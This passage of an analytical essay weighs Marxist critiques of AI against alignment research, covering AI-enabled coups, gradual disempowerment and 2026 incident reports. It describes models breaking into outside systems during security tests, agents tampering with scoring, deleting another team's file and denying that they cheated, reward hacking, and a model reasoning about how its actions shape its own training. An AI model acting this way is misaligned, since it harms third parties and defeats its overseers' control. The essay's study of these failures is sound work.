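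A firm's goal is also easy to find out, because its annual report states its profits. Everyone agrees that an oil company seeks profit, and they argue about whether it should. With a language model, developers may not know what goal the training produced. Critics of capital can teach us a lot about systems that faithfully pursue a bad goal, but much less about systems whose goal nobody can identify.

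### Whose wishes?

Chiang has since said that most of our worries about technology are really "fears or anxiety about how capitalism will use technology", according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. If he is right, the important question about an AI system is who uses it and for what.

*The Obscure Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Cugurullo 2026, first published in English in 2024) builds a Marxist critique of the alignment problem on that question. Cugurullo criticizes the 2023 letter that asked for a pause. He thinks its writers imagine that machines have a will of their own, believe that the development of AI has escaped human control, and expect engineers and philosophers to regain it. People have seen a soul in new machines since the steam engine. Marx wrote of the factory's "demonic power", but he knew that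 a factory owner stood behind it. Cugurullo finds similar figures behind AI, such as governments with national AI strategies and the Saudi crown prince, who planned the new desert region of Neom around automated services. He argues that a small minority controls AI and everyone else never did, so humanity hasn't lost control of it.

This is right about who decides where the technology goes. But controlling a technology's development is different from controlling what a particular system does. The crown prince can order that algorithms run his city's services, but his order doesn't determine how they will behave when something unforeseen happens. Cugurullo himself cites the computer scientist Sam Bowman's view that a precise explanation of a language model's behaviour would be too complex for any human to understand. If Bowman is right, then roughly as the letter said, the powerful minority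 is steering something it doesn't understand.

*Aligned with Whom?* (2022), by the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, distinguishes direct from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever it does to others, and socially aligned if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it makes them more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed at direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he knows about the polarisation and carries on, the same software is doing what he wants but failing at social alignment.

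Cugurullo wants citizens to have a say over Mark's company. This would deal with the case where Mark doesn't care but, like Mühlhoff's regulation of companies, wouldn't solve the technical problem in the case where he is dismayed.

Social alignment needs an account of what society wants, and there may not be one. Suppose a town has saved some money by using AI, and three residents vote on how to spend it. Ana ranks schools first, then parks, then a tax cut. Ben ranks parks first, then a tax cut, then schools. Cleo ranks a tax cut first, then schools, then parks. Schools beat parks, parks beat the tax cut, and the tax cut beats schools, each by two votes to one, so the group has no consistent ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, under a few modest conditions, no rule for combining rankings can always avoid this problem unless it lets one person decide everything.

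Korinek and Balwit therefore set a weaker requirement. People who can't agree on a complete ranking may still nearly all agree on parts of it, for example that saving lives is good. A system is socially aligned if it never goes against those agreed parts, and people have to settle the rest through politics. Critical theorists will want to know where the agreement came from. Korinek and Balwit count a system as socially aligned when it helps one corporation take customers from another, since society's norms permit competition. A Marxist would start by questioning those norms. But somebody then has to decide what society would want without those norms. Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist who enforces a mistaken idea of society's wishes becomes a dictator, and this has happened in Marxist states.

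The Brazilian philosopher Nythamar de Oliveira comes closest to merging the two literatures directly. *A decolonial critical theory of artificial intelligence* quotes Bostrom's warning that a superintelligence need not share human values such as benevolence, and treats moral alignment as the core of the wider problem of aligning AI with human values. De Oliveira thinks that both AI ethics and critical theory have failed the world's most vulnerable people, and he objects to Waelen equating the two fields. By his figures, over 100 million people in Brazil lack sewerage, while the country's Supreme Court uses AI to sort its cases. He also reports the paradox that the people a system affects least have the most influence over how it affects everyone else.

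De Oliveira makes little use of Bostrom's thesis in the rest of the paper, which turns to Foucault, Habermas and digital inclusion. He shows that a critical theorist can accept the thesis without giving anything up, but he doesn't ask what would follow if the system ignored rich and poor alike.

### Obedient machines

Alignment researchers have their own reason to ask "aligned with whom?", because a perfectly obedient AI would be very useful for seizing power. In 2025 several of them began to study how a small group could use AI to take over a country.

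A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev, special forces in Moscow refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within three days. A leader whose drones, surveillance and ministries ran on AI systems loyal to one person would not have to worry about such refusals. The loyalty might be open, or someone at the developer might have secretly trained it into the systems before the government bought them.

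Such a coup would be a success for direct alignment, because the system would do exactly what its operator wanted. Better training methods would make it more dependable. This example, which comes from safety researchers, is the strongest support for critics who say that alignment research serves whoever owns the machine.

People plotting to take over a country with AI would still have an alignment problem. They would have to give an AI system enormous power quickly, and they could hardly ask many people to check its behaviour, since each checker would be a possible witness. If the system had hidden aims of its own, this would give it a very good opportunity to pursue them, and it might end up controlling the country instead of the plotters.

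### Gradual disempowerment

The scenario that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to plot anything. They use "alignment" for societies as well as machines, to mean how far a system gives people what they want. People keep economies, cultures and states aligned partly on purpose, by voting, boycotting or going on strike. But Kulveit and colleagues think most of this alignment is unintended, and arises because these systems have always needed people to run.

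Wages make up about 60 percent of American output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. Companies pay people to work, and people spend the money, so companies produce what people want, such as coffee. If AI does the work, the money goes elsewhere and production follows it. This can happen without any employer wanting it, because a firm that has humans check every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. People will also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes the machines more necessary.

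Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of the resulting loss. People might stay comfortable while most economic activity no longer had anything to do with them or, more severely, machines might outbid them for land and energy until even necessities became too expensive.

In culture, people had some protection because ideas needed human hosts, and a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and read texts, so an idea could spread without benefiting anyone. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Journalists and users wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and other companies' models could soon play the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because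 machines could easily reproduce it.

States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, so governments have had to educate the population, keep it reasonably content and often give it the vote. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil and so have less need to listen to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, with machines as its police officers and clerks, would need its citizens less than any oil state does.

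Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one of the three to keep the others in check only shifts the burden. If the state taxed the machines and supported the people they replaced, for instance, people who used to pay for the state would live on what it gave them. Their livelihoods would then depend on the goodwill of a government that no longer needed their support. Companies, meanwhile, could spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising to remove whatever limits remained.

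A proposed tax on AI output illustrates the trap. *Position* (2026) recommends taxing the tokens that language models process, before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty" despite their countries' oil, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi citizens do lack a way to dismiss their government, which is the comparison Kulveit and colleagues need. A token tax would pay for schools and pensions, but it would also make the state depend on income from machines, so its supporters would need another way to secure citizens' power over the government.

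The process may begin before machines replace anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will first compete against teams that combine people and AI assistants. If members of those teams let the assistant's values replace their own, and the teams still win because they are faster, important work will reflect less and less of what people care about.

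### What a strike can stop

Marxists should find this argument familiar, since they have always held that workers have power because employers need them. Suppose an economy has ten equally important processes. If all ten need workers, a general strike stops everything. If nine can run without workers, the same strike, with the same solidarity, stops only a tenth of the economy, and the government can wait for it to end. According to the labour theory of automation, workers have a claim on the machines because people like them supplied the knowledge. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether anyone would still have to heed that claim.

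The example assumes that the processes are independent. If they form a chain, like a port, a railway and a power station, the workers who run the last human link can stop all ten. So a strike by a few hundred air traffic controllers can do more damage than one by a million waiters. Workers' power therefore depends on which jobs they do as well as on how many of them the economy needs, and it could last until automation is almost complete. It might even grow for a while. In the economic model that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce, wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse shortly before the last tasks are automated. While wages were rising, people would have good reason to think the theory had been refuted.

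Something similar has happened before on a smaller scale. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that coal gave workers unusual power, because it took many miners, railwaymen and dockers to handle it, and they could cut off a country's energy. They used that power to win the vote and social insurance. Oil flowed through pipelines that needed fewer workers, so strikes lost much of their force. Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to nearly everything people do. The revolution that Dyer-Witheford and colleagues hope for in *Inhuman Power* would also need that leverage.

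### Would people let it happen?

The main published objection comes from Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, a charge critical theorists often make against forecasts of AI. Jedlička says that the feedback loops they describe only make things worse, and that the people in their scenario look on passively. Real people interpret what is happening to them and organise. The Luddites smashed looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers struck over AI in 2023. Jedlička expects a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, and people it has pushed aside. Because people will act on what they expect, this conflict might break out long before the machines are powerful enough to cause it directly.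 He calls such a rupture a social singularity. He also doubts that the United States, Europe and China would all follow the same path.

Jedlička is right that the scenario includes too little politics. But his examples suggest that resistance works while the other side still needs the people who resist. The writers won limits on AI after a 148-day strike because the studios couldn't yet make their programmes without them. The Luddites faced soldiers and a law that made machine-breaking a hanging offence, and he concedes that their direct impact was short-lived. His objection is therefore mainly a reason to expect a fight and to have it early, and it offers little comfort because the fight may be bloody.

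Other critics trust elections to keep people in control. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a special kind of company to make AI agents legally accountable, answers the worry about disempowerment by saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that elected officials would still control much, even if elections continued.

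Pensioners are better evidence for the optimists. Most do no paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Norway also supports the optimists' case, because it found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy. Oil income therefore doesn't have to corrupt a state whose institutions were already strong. But workers pay for pensions and expect to draw one themselves, and Norway still needs its people to teach, nurse and pay income tax. No country has tested how much the vote protects people when hardly anyone's work is needed.

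The thesis also needs to distinguish handing over tasks from losing power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) bases this distinction on reversibility. People who let machines run the railways have not lost power if they can still challenge the machines' decisions and change the arrangement. Disempowerment is permanent when people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. This makes the thesis easier to apply, since one can ask whether the people who depend on a particular system could still switch to something else. It also makes the worst outcome hard to confirm in time, because calling a loss permanent is a claim about the future.

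Critical theorists could adopt this argument more easily than any other about AI and catastrophe, because it concerns labour, dependence and the state, and doesn't depend on a machine having a will of its own. They would have to accept that AI can do most human work, which many of them still doubt.

### Against everyone's wishes

In each of these accounts, somebody gets what they asked for. The oil company's shareholders get their dividend, and the leader of the coup gets power. Even in gradual disempowerment, each employer who replaces staff with machines gets cheaper work, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that every AI system might be following its instructions. The harm comes from who gives the instructions, or from their combined effect.

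The alignment problem also includes systems that follow nobody's instructions. OpenAI did not order its agents to attack Hugging Face, and the attack led to a lawsuit and did not profit shareholders. Competition between companies may explain the careless testing, but it does not explain what the agents did next, just as it does not explain why the hiring agent falsified records. The attack would have been just as unexpected if OpenAI's workers had owned the data centre as a cooperative.

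Gradual disempowerment would make such a system harder to stop. To move money or weapons today, an AI agent usually has to get past clerks, guards and engineers who might ask why. As machines take over those jobs, a society loses people who could refuse to work or raise the alarm, whether the danger comes from a tyrant or from the AI itself.

In his manuscripts of 1844, Marx observed that the worker's product confronts the worker as an alien power, and asked to whom that power belonged. He considered the gods, then nature, and concluded that it could only belong to another human being. If we apply his answer to the attack on Hugging Face, we can identify the company that should pay for the damage, but not anyone who wanted the attack to happen.

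## What in alignment research would critical theory reject, and is it right to?

A critical theorist may grant that nobody wanted the attack on Hugging Face and still think alignment research is the wrong response to it. They are likely to say that "human values" means nothing in a society divided by class, that technical fixes don't change who holds power, and that a machine has no goals of its own to align.

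### Whose values are "human values"?

*The Questions Concerning the Ethics of AI* (2026), published in the online magazine &&& (Triple Ampersand), makes the bluntest attack on the phrase. Its author, who edits a journal in the philosophy of technology, proposes two tests for any ethical question about a technology. The first is whether the question takes the existing economic order for granted and so leaves no room for changing it. The second is whether the question would lose its point if society owned the means of production.

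Researchers who ask whether hiring software treats applicants fairly assume that people have to compete for wages. One objection from critical theory is that nobody would compete in this way in a society that organised work according to need, so there would be no competition to make fair. This goes a little too far, because even that society would have to decide who trains as a surgeon, and a program that marked women down would be unfair to them there too.

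The author argues that humanity has no common interest for an aligned machine to serve, because capitalism divides people into owners, who want profit, and workers, whose interests conflict with it. In the author's view only socialism would serve everyone, so the only legitimate alignment problem is whether a technology serves socialism. The author thinks a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a weapon treats violence as a matter of individual conduct and ignores an economy that depends on making weapons. The author also assumes that ChatGPT would decline to help start a revolutionary civil war in America.

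That assumption is probably correct, and a chatbot that won't help overthrow a government in effect supports that government. But not every refusal favours one class. Refusing to help engineer a deadly virus protects people of every class and political view, because the virus would kill them all just as readily.

Alignment researchers have also become much more careful about the phrase. In 2020 Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued that their task is to find principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to discover the true morality and build it into machines. He considered three sources for such principles: the overlap between moral traditions, the rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and voting.

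In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three ways a model could serve people who disagree. If residents ask whether their town should close a polluting factory, the model could set out the whole range of reasonable answers, answer from whichever point of view the resident chooses, or, over many conversations, give each answer as often as the town's residents would. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argued in 2025 that developers owe a justification to the people a system affects, and should therefore align it with principles produced by a fair process. Anthropic, in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, asks the model to be something that people of many traditions and worldviews would have reason to welcome.

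A critic can still ask who decides which answers are reasonable, and whether abolishing wage labour would be one of them. A consultation also isn't very fair if one participant owns the model and can ignore the result. Gabriel and Keeling's standard strengthens this objection, because it is hard to see why a company should have to justify its model's behaviour to the public but not its ownership of the model. The essay's first test works well here, since much of this research does take the company for granted.

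Preventing extinction requires far less agreement than any of these schemes does. An owner and an employee who disagree about wages, religion and the factory can still agree that they both want to stay alive. Korinek and Balwit's weaker requirement, that a system should never go against what nearly everyone agrees on, is enough for this purpose.

They may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose an early release would earn a company's founder a billion dollars and has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone. The founder may think this is worth it. The person who cleans the founder's office runs the same risk and gains almost nothing. Class matters a great deal here because it is a reason to take the decision away from the founder, but it doesn't make the risk any less real for the cleaner.

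### Can the repairs wait?

Pasquinelli rejects proposals to hard-code ethical rules into AI and robots because they ignore automation's political purpose. Mühlhoff's manifesto dismisses technical fixes on similar grounds. Pasquinelli sees a technical system as a "crystallization of a productive social process" that preserves the hierarchies of the society that made it. He therefore wants critics to take the AI monopolies apart dataset by dataset and trace each piece back to the people it came from. One of his examples of such work is Turkopticon, a website where workers on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks can review the people who hire them.

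He also thinks that AI replaces managers before it replaces workers, as when a delivery app tells its riders where to go. A hard-coded rule that the app must never lie to riders would be good, but the company would still set their pay.

Developers of language models rarely hard-code such rules, but the complaint applies equally to a reward for honesty. The complaint shows that technical work is not enough. Pasquinelli's further claim, that the political step must come first, is harder to defend. British miners' leaders campaigned for government safety inspectors in the 1840s, about a century before the state took over the mines. Better ventilation may have made private ownership easier to tolerate, but miners needed breathable air while the mines were still privately owned.

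A decision Anthropic made about one of its models shows how closely the two kinds of work depend on each other. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other people's computer systems during security tests. The worst involved Claude Mythos 5, of which Anthropic had trained two versions. It trained one with early forms of exercises meant to teach the model its limits. One such exercise sets a task that is impossible for a legitimate reason and rewards the model only if it accepts failure. For the other version, Anthropic left these exercises out and penalised needless questions to the user.

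Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made a model lazy. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers started from a half-trained Mythos 5 and scored each version's tendency to argue itself into doing what it shouldn't, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The half-trained model averaged about 5.2, the released version 4.1, and a version trained with more of the exercises 2.8.

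A critic will notice that Anthropic considered what its customers would like, while the people whose systems Mythos 5 later broke into had no say. That is a political fault. But nobody knew how well the exercises worked until somebody ran the experiment, so a democratically elected board would have had the same weak evidence.

The &&& essay gives another reason to distrust repairs, which is that they stabilise an unjust system. They can do this, since a company that fixes the bias in its hiring software may keep using it for another ten years. But anyone who opposes repairs for this reason is betting that the damage done in the meantime can be undone later, which makes no sense if the damage is a permanent loss of control.

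### Ends nobody chose

If AI is only a social process in material form, any goals it has must be people's goals. The incidents of 2026 are a good test of this idea because investigators have closely examined what the AI systems did and the written reasoning the systems produced as they acted.

In all four of Anthropic's cases, the model's task was to find a piece of hidden information on a target computer in a fictional scenario. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Mythos 5 published harmful software that outside systems installed, and it then entered a security company's database.

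Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it no longer thought this was the whole explanation. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual pieces of the original evidence, without the earlier work, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Something about being in the middle of the task seems to have biased the model's reading of the evidence.

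Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

The critics can find support in this report. People set the task, trained the models and misconfigured the test. Anthropic found no evidence that any model had a goal beyond its assigned task, and no attempt to hide what the models had done. If an end of one's own means a purpose that does not come from society, the models showed no sign of having one.

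But the worry about misalignment doesn't require such a purpose. Anthropic wanted its models to solve the exercise without breaking into strangers' computers. Mythos 5 behaved as if the goal were only to solve the exercise. That simpler goal came from human instructions and training, though no one wanted it pursued this way.

Some evidence connects this sort of behaviour to rewards. Anthropic's researchers built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and ran eight of the company's released models in it, none of which attacked. They also ran a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that they had trained to be more willing to cheat for rewards, and it carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs. All nine models came from the same company and the same economic system.

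The rates at which different companies' models cheat support a similar point. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

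| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All these companies sell AI in the same market, so the profit motive alone can't explain why one model cheats nearly eighty times as often as another. Even Google's own three models differ. A Marxist could answer that Flash is Google's cheaper line and that companies spend less on the safety of cheap products. That may well be part of the explanation, but Google would still have to know which safety work to spend the money on.

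The most worrying report for the longer term is *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The researchers noticed that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasons about how its present actions will shape future models through training. They say they hadn't tried to provoke this and that the test scenarios didn't mention training. A model could use such reasoning to protect a bad goal from training, though GLM-5.3 seems to have been protecting goals that it took to be its developers' own. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of the model's attempts during training to work out what would earn a reward.

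These reports show that current systems sometimes do things nobody asked for, and that their developers can't always say why. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and didn't find one, and its tests before release had not revealed anything so severe. The reports are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. As far as anyone can tell, none of these models had a long-term plan to gain power, and GLM-5.3's reasoning is only one part of the deception that Bostrom feared.

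Models also don't behave steadily worse as they become more capable. In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, while the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. But the British government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The institute had tested five leading models on security tasks in July, and all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

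Anthropic thinks current training methods can probably fix the specific faults it found, but it also says nobody knows how to make extremely powerful future models reliably safe. The company has an interest in both statements, since it sells these models and campaigns for a slower pace of development. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, which may settle some doubts about its account.

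### A laboratory without shareholders

The &&& essay's second test is more useful than the essay's own use of it suggests. The essay applies the test in detail to fairness but never really to alignment. It does say that people could begin to ask about AI's alignment with humanity only once they understood humanity's interest as socialist, which suggests that alignment would pass the test, because the question would still have a point then.

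Suppose a country has socialised its industry, and one of its AI laboratories is a cooperative with 300 members. The members vote to train a model that repairs hospital software. The model gets a reward whenever a repaired program passes a set of tests. Like most tests, these are imperfect, and the model can also pass them by storing the expected answers without fixing the fault.

Say that an honest repair passes the tests in 30 percent of attempts and the shortcut passes in 90 percent. At first the model tries the shortcut only once in a hundred attempts, so the odds of its using it are 1 to 99. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each round of training changes how often the model uses a method in proportion to how often that method succeeds. The shortcut succeeds three times as often, so its odds triple every round:

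odds after *n* rounds = 3ⁿ / 99

After five rounds, the odds that the model uses the shortcut are 243 to 99, or 71 percent of its attempts. After ten rounds, the share is more than 99 percent, and the calculation doesn't depend on who owns the laboratory.

Experiments suggest that models take such shortcuts readily. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Of those that then saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94 percent cheated too. A critic could fairly reply that commercial companies trained all six models. But the cooperative's model would learn from the cooperative's own tests, which have the same kind of flaw.

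The cooperative does have advantages. No investor is waiting for a release, so its members can spend another year on tests. They have no trade secrets to protect, so they can publish every failure and let other laboratories look for the flaw. If other countries have made the same changes, there may be no race either, although socialist states have also been rivals, as when the Soviet Union and China fought over their border in 1969.

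These advantages let more people check the model's work. With the same numbers, if the members catch half of the shortcuts and give them no reward, the shortcut still succeeds in 45 percent of attempts and keeps spreading. They have to catch more than two thirds before honest repairs do better. On harder faults, where an honest repair passes only 5 percent of the time, they have to catch more than 94 percent. A generous public budget could pay for a lot of checking, but the checkers also have to recognise shortcuts, which gets harder as the model becomes a better programmer than they are. If the cooperative runs many agents together, catching a cheat may not be enough, because most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected".

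The model may also behave differently once it leaves training. The members would presumably train it on mock hospitals, because no decent laboratory would give a half-trained model access to real patients' records. Anthropic suspects that models trained mostly in simulations may tend to assume they are in one when unsure. A model that had learned to delete mock records without consequences might then do the same in a real hospital. A more considerate laboratory would rely more on simulations, so good intentions don't remove this problem and could make it slightly worse.

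The members also could not settle the matter by watching the model closely during training. Researchers at OpenAI found that some models reason so elaborately about tests and rewards that it is hard to tell whether they think they are in training.

Socialising the laboratory would therefore remove the pressure for profit, most of the secrecy and perhaps the race. Its members would still have a reward that fails to capture what they meant and a model that may act differently outside training. Similarly, public owners of coal mines could decide to spend more on ventilation, but the gas was still explosive. The British state took over the country's coal mines in 1947, and four years later an explosion at Easington Colliery killed 83 people.

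A better reply for a critic is that such a society might never build the dangerous system. The &&& piece predicts that goods that serve no social or aesthetic need will disappear under socialism. Pasquinelli wants a culture of invention that never completely hands over agency and intelligence to automation. People with no investors to satisfy might be content with good hospital software and stop well short of superintelligence. That would protect them better than any known training method. Yudkowsky wants something close to this, though he doesn't expect a revolution to bring it about.

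However, a socialist society would have its own reasons to keep developing AI. Some citizens would have children with incurable diseases, and others would be tired of cleaning sewers. If the cooperative's members proposed a far more capable model, voters would need a reason to refuse. The most obvious is that nobody knows how to make such a model do what people want, and anyone who gives that reason is taking the alignment problem seriously.

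People can also refuse to build something without first socialising the economy. In 1972 the United States and Britain, both capitalist countries, signed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union, where the state owned industry, signed it too, but then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.
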